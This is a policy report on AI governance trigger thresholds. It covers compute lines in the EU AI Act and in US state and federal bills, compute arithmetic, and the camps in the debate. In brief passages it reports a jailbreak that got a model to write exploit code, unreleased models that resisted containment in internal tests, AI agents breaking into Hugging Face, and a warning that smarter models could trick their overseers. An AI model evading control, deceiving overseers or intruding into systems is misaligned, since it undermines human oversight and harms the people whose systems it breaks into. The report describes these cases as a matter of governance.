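# Trigger thresholds in AI governance: where agreement on testing and reporting ends

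## What is a trigger threshold, and what have rival camps already agreed on?

A trigger threshold in AI governance is the level at which a rule starts to apply to an AI model or the company that makes it. The level may be an amount of computing power, a capability, or an amount of harm the model could cause. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and many of their critics have settled on much the same tools for overseeing the most capable models, including safety tests and published safety plans. They still disagree about which models those tools should cover and what a test has to show before anyone may hold a model back.

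In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had that argument over a model already on sale. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of a model with strong hacking ability, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from accessing that ability. Amazon researchers then found a way around the safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

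An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Anthropic, which had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak technique, disagreed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

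Both sides accepted that the jailbreak worked, but they disagreed about how serious it was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. But in Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government may also have had a motive unrelated to where the line should be drawn. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

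Still, no public rule stated how bad a jailbreak had to be before Commerce could act. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for its technical evaluations and criteria (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic wrote that day that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on jailbreaks.

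### The terms

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations, and 10^26 is ten times that. Engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which measures a chip's speed, but the legal thresholds are totals. *Compute reporting* means telling a government that a training run has passed, or will pass, a set amount of compute.

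An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws without help. A *safety framework* is a developer's document describing how it tests for catastrophic risks from its most advanced models and what it does about them. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), written for the policy group LawAI, gives roughly this definition and distinguishes a framework from a *model card*, which accompanies one release and reports that model's capabilities, limits and test results. In an *audit*, an independent body checks whether the developer's precautions are adequate and whether it follows its own framework.

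Thresholds have two uses. A *scope trigger* determines which models or companies a rule covers, and so who must publish a framework, report an incident or hire an auditor. A *restriction trigger* determines when development, release or use must stop, slow down or meet new conditions. Setting them wrong has very different consequences. If a scope trigger is too low, firms whose models pose little danger face unnecessary paperwork and audit fees. A restriction trigger that is too low deprives users of a useful product, while one that is too high leaves a dangerous product in use.

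Rule-makers also have to choose what to measure:

- A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute. The framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also pass a financial test, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.
- A *capability threshold* is something a model can do. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide how much cyber capability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
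- A *risk threshold* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Under a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October 2026, the government could block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Those figures fix the severity. How probable the harm has to be is a separate choice.

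The compute and capability examples here are scope triggers, and the risk example is a restriction trigger, but any of these measures can be used for either kind of trigger. For example, a ban on training above a fixed number of FLOP would use compute as a restriction trigger.

### The camps

The people in these disputes sort better by what they want done than by where they work.

Some people want AI development to stop, or to proceed at a deliberately controlled pace. Outside the companies, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group PauseAI have called for an international halt. Some people inside the leading developers now share this view. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that the companies' unreleased models had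 proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. This is a clearer case than Fable 5, because the people disagreeing work for the same firms and are arguing about the same models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly supported the milder position, pacing, by backing his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development.

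Others would restrict a model only when it presents a danger that the rules have named in advance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would let the government block a model only if it presented an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. He said much stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not want to legislate for that yet.

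OpenAI also belongs to this group, though the government tests in its June proposal could not block a release. So do policy researchers who don't fully support either company's plan. Bullock supports federal transparency and audit rules like those in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democratic member of the House. He opposes the draft as written because it would override too many state laws. Relations within this group can be bad. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked, some safety advocates were "viscerally angry", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. They thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the text.

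Opponents of broad regulation worry about startups and about losing ground to China. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser at the time of the Fable 5 dispute, is the most prominent. Axios reported that he kept licensing out of the June executive order to avoid what he considers "regulatory capture" by the biggest laboratories, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they govern. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but he thought the bill as drafted would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The China argument comes mainly from the administration as a whole, which since January 2025 has treated burdensome regulation as an obstacle to winning an AI race.

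These camps are not sharply divided. Altman favours limits on development, but his company proposed tests that could not stop a release. In the Fable 5 affair, an administration hostile to licensing imposed what Bullock calls a de facto licensing regime on Anthropic, which wants government to have the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic restated that view in the same statement that attacked the order, but argued that the power should come from a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

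### The shared instruments

The broadest evidence of agreement is *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine texts: six US state bills (two from California and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, and a transparency proposal by Anthropic. Four obligations appear in all nine. Developers must adopt a safety framework, publish it (possibly with redactions), assess the risks of their models, and take measures to reduce those risks. Every text except Anthropic's also calls for security measures, such as protecting a model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it. Many require developers to report incidents, with varying deadlines.

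The same comparison found that the nine texts differ on which developers, models and risks to cover and on how much harm counts as catastrophic. The US bills set high compute, cost or revenue thresholds and define catastrophe by deaths and the dollar value of damage. The EU sets lower thresholds, can designate smaller models directly, and counts harms such as rights violations and environmental damage.

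The nine texts were not written independently, though. The transparency sections of the California, New York and Illinois laws are substantially identical, according to Bullock, and the Great American AI Act copies some of California's wording almost verbatim. The consensus also partly reflects what developers would accept. CSIS observes that the most burdensome proposals failed and that those which became law mirror what the industry already did. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully; the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York dropped this requirement.

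Agreement is also weaker on outside audits than on published frameworks. New York's bill originally required third-party evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement. California's legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final text, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois made audits mandatory. Compute reporting is not one of the four common duties, and the US bills use compute mostly to decide who is covered.

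OpenAI's federal blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, goes further than most of the state laws. It asks for severe-risk evaluations, published frameworks, transparency reports and a yearly independent audit of large developers, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's (2026) provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. It also calls for mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could ship anyway. Khan points out that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", a term on which the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend, and leaves open where the frontier tier begins. A developer can therefore endorse nearly every instrument on the list without committing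 to a threshold.

The White House moved in the same direction, though it had started out much more hostile to regulation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and an order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Soon afterwards, according to CSIS, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett spoke of a process for releasing models only once they were "proven safe". Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting CAISI test their models before release.

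The order that followed on 2 June was milder than Hassett's remark. It sets up classified tests of cyber capability and a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. It also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government soon went further than the order. Besides the controls on Anthropic's models, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that the controls had been a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, according to Swift (2026) in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*.

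The evidence of overlap is thinnest for people who want a halt. They wrote none of the nine texts, and some of them doubt the instruments themselves. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people could trick their overseers, and that many existing safety schemes would then "sort of go out the window". For the wider AI safety community, the evidence is an informed guess from Bullock, who thinks an overwhelming majority would back the Great American AI Act or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk.

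This report examines the claim that these camps agree on instruments such as testing and reporting but disagree about the trigger threshold, the level of compute, capability or risk at which a duty or restriction begins. If the claim is right, their disputes should be mainly about where to set the threshold, and should ease once they agree on one.

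## What do the 10^25 and 10^26 lines in current law cover?

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier AI laws to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer whose model exceeds either threshold takes on documentation and reporting duties, and in the EU testing duties as well, but can keep training and selling the model.

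### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the training run begins. It needs to know how many parameters the model will have and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model will process in training. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

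Take two invented models, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. The first has 70 billion parameters:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is under both lines. The second model has 400 billion parameters, which gives 3.6 × 10^25, above the European line and below the American one. To reach 10^26, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens, or build a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters and train it on 15 trillion tokens.

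Many recent models use a *mixture-of-experts* design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. The laws count operations, and the unused parameters perform none on that token, so the estimate should use the active parameters rather than the total. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24, a tenth of the dense figure and below both lines, although its total parameter count would be the same.

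The formula also leaves out the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other, and it covers only ordinary training, in which the model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates answers (about two operations per parameter per token) and then learns from them (about six more). If the dense 400-billion-parameter model went through reinforcement learning on 20 trillion tokens of its own output, that stage would add 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 10^26. This is far more reinforcement learning than pretraining, but the example shows why it matters whether a law counts the later stages, as the state laws do.

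### Chip-hours and dollars

Developers can also estimate a run's compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. Working backwards from a legal threshold, with a price per chip-hour, gives the cost of reaching it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did this for Nvidia's H100 chip in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024). He assumed 8-bit arithmetic at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, 40% efficiency and a bulk price of $2 per chip-hour. At that speed and efficiency, each chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. He added 50% to the cost for bugs, cluster failures and "general screwups".

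The same assumptions price the two invented dense models:

| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost with half added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 (70 billion parameters) | 2.2 million | 9 days | $4.4 million | $6.6 million |
| **10^25** | 3.5 million | 14 days | $6.9 million | $10.4 million |
| 3.6 × 10^25 (400 billion parameters) | 12.5 million | 52 days | $25 million | $37.5 million |
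| **10^26** | 34.7 million | 145 days | $69 million | $104 million |

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. An H100 runs at about half the speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which would double the chip-hours and the cost. The laws count an operation the same at either precision. Clark estimated $119 million for 10^26 operations on the older A100 chip, before any allowance for failures. The prices are also more than two years old and cover only the chips for the run itself, not staff, data or earlier experiments.

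Still, the table gives a rough idea of who is near each line. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, including European ones such as Mistral. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected.

### Where the 10^26 line came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 figure as a placeholder. The order required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined mainly by dangerous capabilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. It told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and until the department did so, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier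 Model”* explains. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. His June 2026 order has no compute figure, but by then state legislators had begun using the 10^26 line.

The version of California's S.B. 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model that *either* used more than 10^26 operations in training *or* could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The performance test would have covered efficient models that needed less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that test with a cost test, and the final version covered a model only if it exceeded 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. This excluded models that used that much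 compute but were cheap to train. Fine-tuned versions of covered models had a separate, lower threshold. The 10^26 line stayed the same, but the final bill would probably have covered far fewer future models.

*Legal Considerations* concluded that the cost test made no immediate difference, because a 10^26 run then cost more than $100 million. On Clark's assumptions this was close, since a run of exactly 10^26 reaches $100 million only if a chip-hour costs at least $2.88. Clark's $2 was a bulk discount price, whereas the bill used average market prices for cloud computing, which were probably higher. Either way, falling chip prices would soon have brought the cost of a 10^26 run below $100 million, and the cost test would then have determined which runs counted, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

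### The EU's 10^25 presumption

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties. Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

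The presumption is rebuttable, so a developer can argue that its model does not present systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. The thresholds in the American state laws lack this flexibility, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not covered, however capable it is.

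The European Commission explained how it would apply these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They set a further line at 10^23 FLOP, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

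Facts about what a model can do override this lower line more easily. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. It exceeds the line but is not general-purpose, so these duties don't apply to it. The Commission chose 10^23 as the typical compute for training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The formula above gives the same figure if "a large amount" means about 17 trillion tokens.

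The European Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but thought it the most suitable option for now. Compute is useful because it combines model size and the amount of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also did not think it feasible to list every capability that makes a model general-purpose.

The 10^25 threshold applies to the *cumulative* compute used in training. A recital to the Act (an explanatory passage, not an operative rule) includes fine-tuning before release and the generation of synthetic training data in that total. The state laws mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but their definitions omit synthetic data. A developer that uses a lot of compute to have one model write training text for another could therefore have a higher total under the EU Act than under California's law.

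The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the modifier becomes the legally responsible provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the dense 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or further training on about five trillion tokens. Few companies that adapt a model for their own customers would come close to that. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

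A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 line (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to EUbusiness, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a frontier model in nearly the same way. It must be a "foundation model", and its training must have taken more than 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or in floating-point arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to the California text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A model released below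 the threshold can therefore cross it later.

A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, which excludes specialised systems however much compute they use. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside all three state laws, though Biden's order would have covered it at 10^23.

The laws define a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and must report serious safety incidents. A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, is a *large frontier developer*. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use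 of their models.

New York's original act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, used a different definition. Much like the final S.B. 1047, it covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered any model made by *distillation* from a frontier model, which means training a new model on a stronger one's outputs and can take far less compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendments Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed both the cost test and the distillation clause. The law now becomes broader as chips get cheaper, but it no longer covers small models distilled from large ones. The revenue test replaced an older one based on spending on compute.

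California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but both require disclosure within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a public-private research consortium.

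Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and hire independent auditors from 1 January 2028. The state house had passed it unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

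The state laws are less clear than the EU's guidelines about companies that modify other people's models. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The result is a frontier model on a plain reading of the definition. But in California and New York a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this company supplied less than a fifth of the total. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

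### The FRONTIER Act and its tiers

The main federal proposal keeps the 10^26 line and changes the financial tests. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Its five original cosponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It has three tiers:

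- A *frontier developer* has trained a model above 10^26, or started to.
- A *large* frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.
- A *very large* frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. Large developers would need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large ones would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions are good enough and whether they keep their own promises.

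These tests would cover different companies than the state laws do. A laboratory that has earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years would be large under the federal bill, but its revenue is far below the $500 million that the states require. A retailer with $2 billion in yearly sales that trained one frontier model and spent $400 million on AI over three years would be large under the state laws but in the lowest federal tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion before selling anything would fall outside the upper tier under every version, because each requires some revenue. Until it released a model, its main duty under the federal bill would be to report critical safety incidents.

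The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. The federal sponsors would therefore override the state laws but keep their compute threshold. US legislators have argued much more about audits, financial tests and preemption than about 10^26. The EU does differ on the number, with a threshold ten times lower.

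The bill is not law. In August, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September markup, the committee session where members amend and vote on a bill. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

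| Rule and status | Line | What counts towards it | Revenue or spending test | Duties that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Operations used to train the model | None | Report to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | 10^25, rebuttable | Cumulative training compute | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
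| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 | Original run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications | More than $500 million revenue last year for "large" | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: safety framework, summaries of internal-use risk |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | As in California | As in California | As in California, with 72-hour incident reports; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee |
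| Illinois SB 315 (signed; main duties from January 2028) | 10^26 | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier (proposed) | 10^26 | Original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and substantial modifications | None | Transparency and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large (proposed) | 10^26 | Same | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months | Adds a safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and reports of catastrophic risk |
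| FRONTIER Act, very large (proposed) | 10^26 | Same | More than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending over 36 months | Adds continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

### What crossing a line does to a model

No rule in the table sets an amount of compute at which training or release must stop. New York came closest. Its original RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This restriction was triggered by risk, and compute only determined which models it could apply to. The March 2026 amendments removed the restriction.

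One partial exception is that, from January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. It does not cover the model's safety, and a company can meet the disclosure requirement by filling in the form.

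The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model in an emergency, but only if there is a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A model trained with far more than 10^26 operations could therefore go years without facing an order.

The fines for breaking the reporting rules are small by these companies' standards. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. Even $3 million is only about 3% of Clark's $104 million figure for a training run at the line. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day could add up to much more.

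### How many models are above each line

According to Rijo, the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, in March 2023. The count is about a year and a half old, so the number today is almost certainly higher.

There is only a rough figure for the higher line. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring wrote that "only a handful" of models exceeded 10^26, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the first projection is right, the American line will soon cover about as many models as the European line did in mid-2025. A fixed line can cover far more of the industry within a few years of becoming law.

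The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models because one developer may release several models a year. Epoch's 33 models came from only 12 developers. A developer writes one safety framework for all its frontier models but must issue a new transparency report for each one it releases, so only part of the paperwork grows with the number of models.

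## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

Training compute identifies the most capable models less well than it did in 2023, when the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with very little compute is still unlikely to be among the best, so a compute threshold remains an easy way to exempt small developers. But the 10^26 threshold now misses some of the models that legislators most wanted to cover. An Anthropic co-founder disclosed in December 2026 that some Claude models that advanced the frontier had been trained with less compute than that.

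### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for using compute as an easy first test to pick out models for closer inspection. A large part of their argument is that a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, while training is still under way.

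Compute is also fairly easy for outsiders to check. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how much computing a customer has used, and can report it without seeing the model's design or training data. To check a claim about capabilities, an outsider needs access to the model and may have to run the tests again.

These advantages would matter little if training compute were unrelated to a model's capabilities. To connect the two, Heim and Koessler relied on *scaling laws*, statistical patterns that link training compute to performance. Models trained with more compute predict text more accurately, and models that do so tend to perform better at other tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will come to depend on it. Each of these relationships is approximate, so Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

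Some have concluded that crossing a compute threshold should trigger only fairly cheap duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and a developer whose model turns out to be harmless should be able to drop precautions it has already taken. EU law treats online platforms in a similar way. A platform with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks it creates, although the number of users is a weak indicator of any particular harm.

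California's SB 53 roughly fits this advice. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill set no particular standards for managing catastrophic risk and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage it.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and was changing too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Many small models were already outperforming much larger ones. One of her examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion.

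The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta about 15 trillion. The usual formula (six operations per parameter per token) gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. So the better model had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. That is still a large difference for models released seven months apart.

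Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the purpose of a compute threshold, which is to serve as a first filter and can be imprecise if a better test follows. They accepted that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and capability, but expected this to happen gradually. They also doubted that improvements made after the main training run would let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

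Hooker was right that a fixed threshold would quickly become outdated. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the leading models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The American threshold of 10^26 was therefore above the frontier, and any model that crossed it would probably have been more capable than anything on the market. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 critique of compute thresholds. By late 2026, a developer could advance the frontier with a model trained on less compute than the threshold.

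Heim and Koessler's practical arguments have held up better. Developers can still work out their compute early and cheaply. But outside checks have probably become harder, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers, which can look to a cloud company much like serving customers. The public has always had to rely heavily on estimates. In July 2024, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU with officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP; the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were estimates.

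### What weakens the link

Researchers keep finding model designs that learn more from each operation, and cleaner or better-chosen training text has a similar effect. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, cites Griffin, a Google DeepMind design in which each output depends on only some of the preceding tokens. Griffin performed about as well as comparable transformers, the standard design, after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For two models of the same size, that would mean less than a sixth of the compute. A single result like this doesn't show that the largest models could save as much, but many smaller savings add up.

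**Reinforcement learning.** Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from existing text. At the time, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to total training compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. That advice is now out of date. In July 2025 xAI wrote that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale".

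The state laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward their thresholds. But reinforcement learning still weakens the link between total compute and capability, because the scaling laws describe what a developer gains from pretraining compute. An operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more ability in mathematics or hacking than another operation of pretraining, and perhaps less general knowledge. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore have quite different abilities.

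Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without those improvements. If every developer uses the same methods, the models trained with the most compute will still tend to be the most capable. But models at a fixed compute threshold will become more capable than the people who set it had in mind.

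Reasoning models use more computation when they answer, because they work through a problem at length before they reply. A 500-token answer from a dense model with 400 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 4 × 10^16 operations, a hundred times as many, and may be much better. None of this counts towards the training total. Users can pay for more reasoning after release, so training compute alone doesn't determine how capable the model will be in use.

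**Distillation.** Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes five trillion tokens of training text, and a start-up uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters:

6 × (20 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

A small model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP on a large model's output uses less than a hundredth of the American threshold. The EU also counts the compute used to generate that synthetic data, here 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the total of 4.6 × 10^24 is still less than half the EU threshold. A distilled model is usually less capable than the model it learned from, but it may keep the ability that worries regulators.

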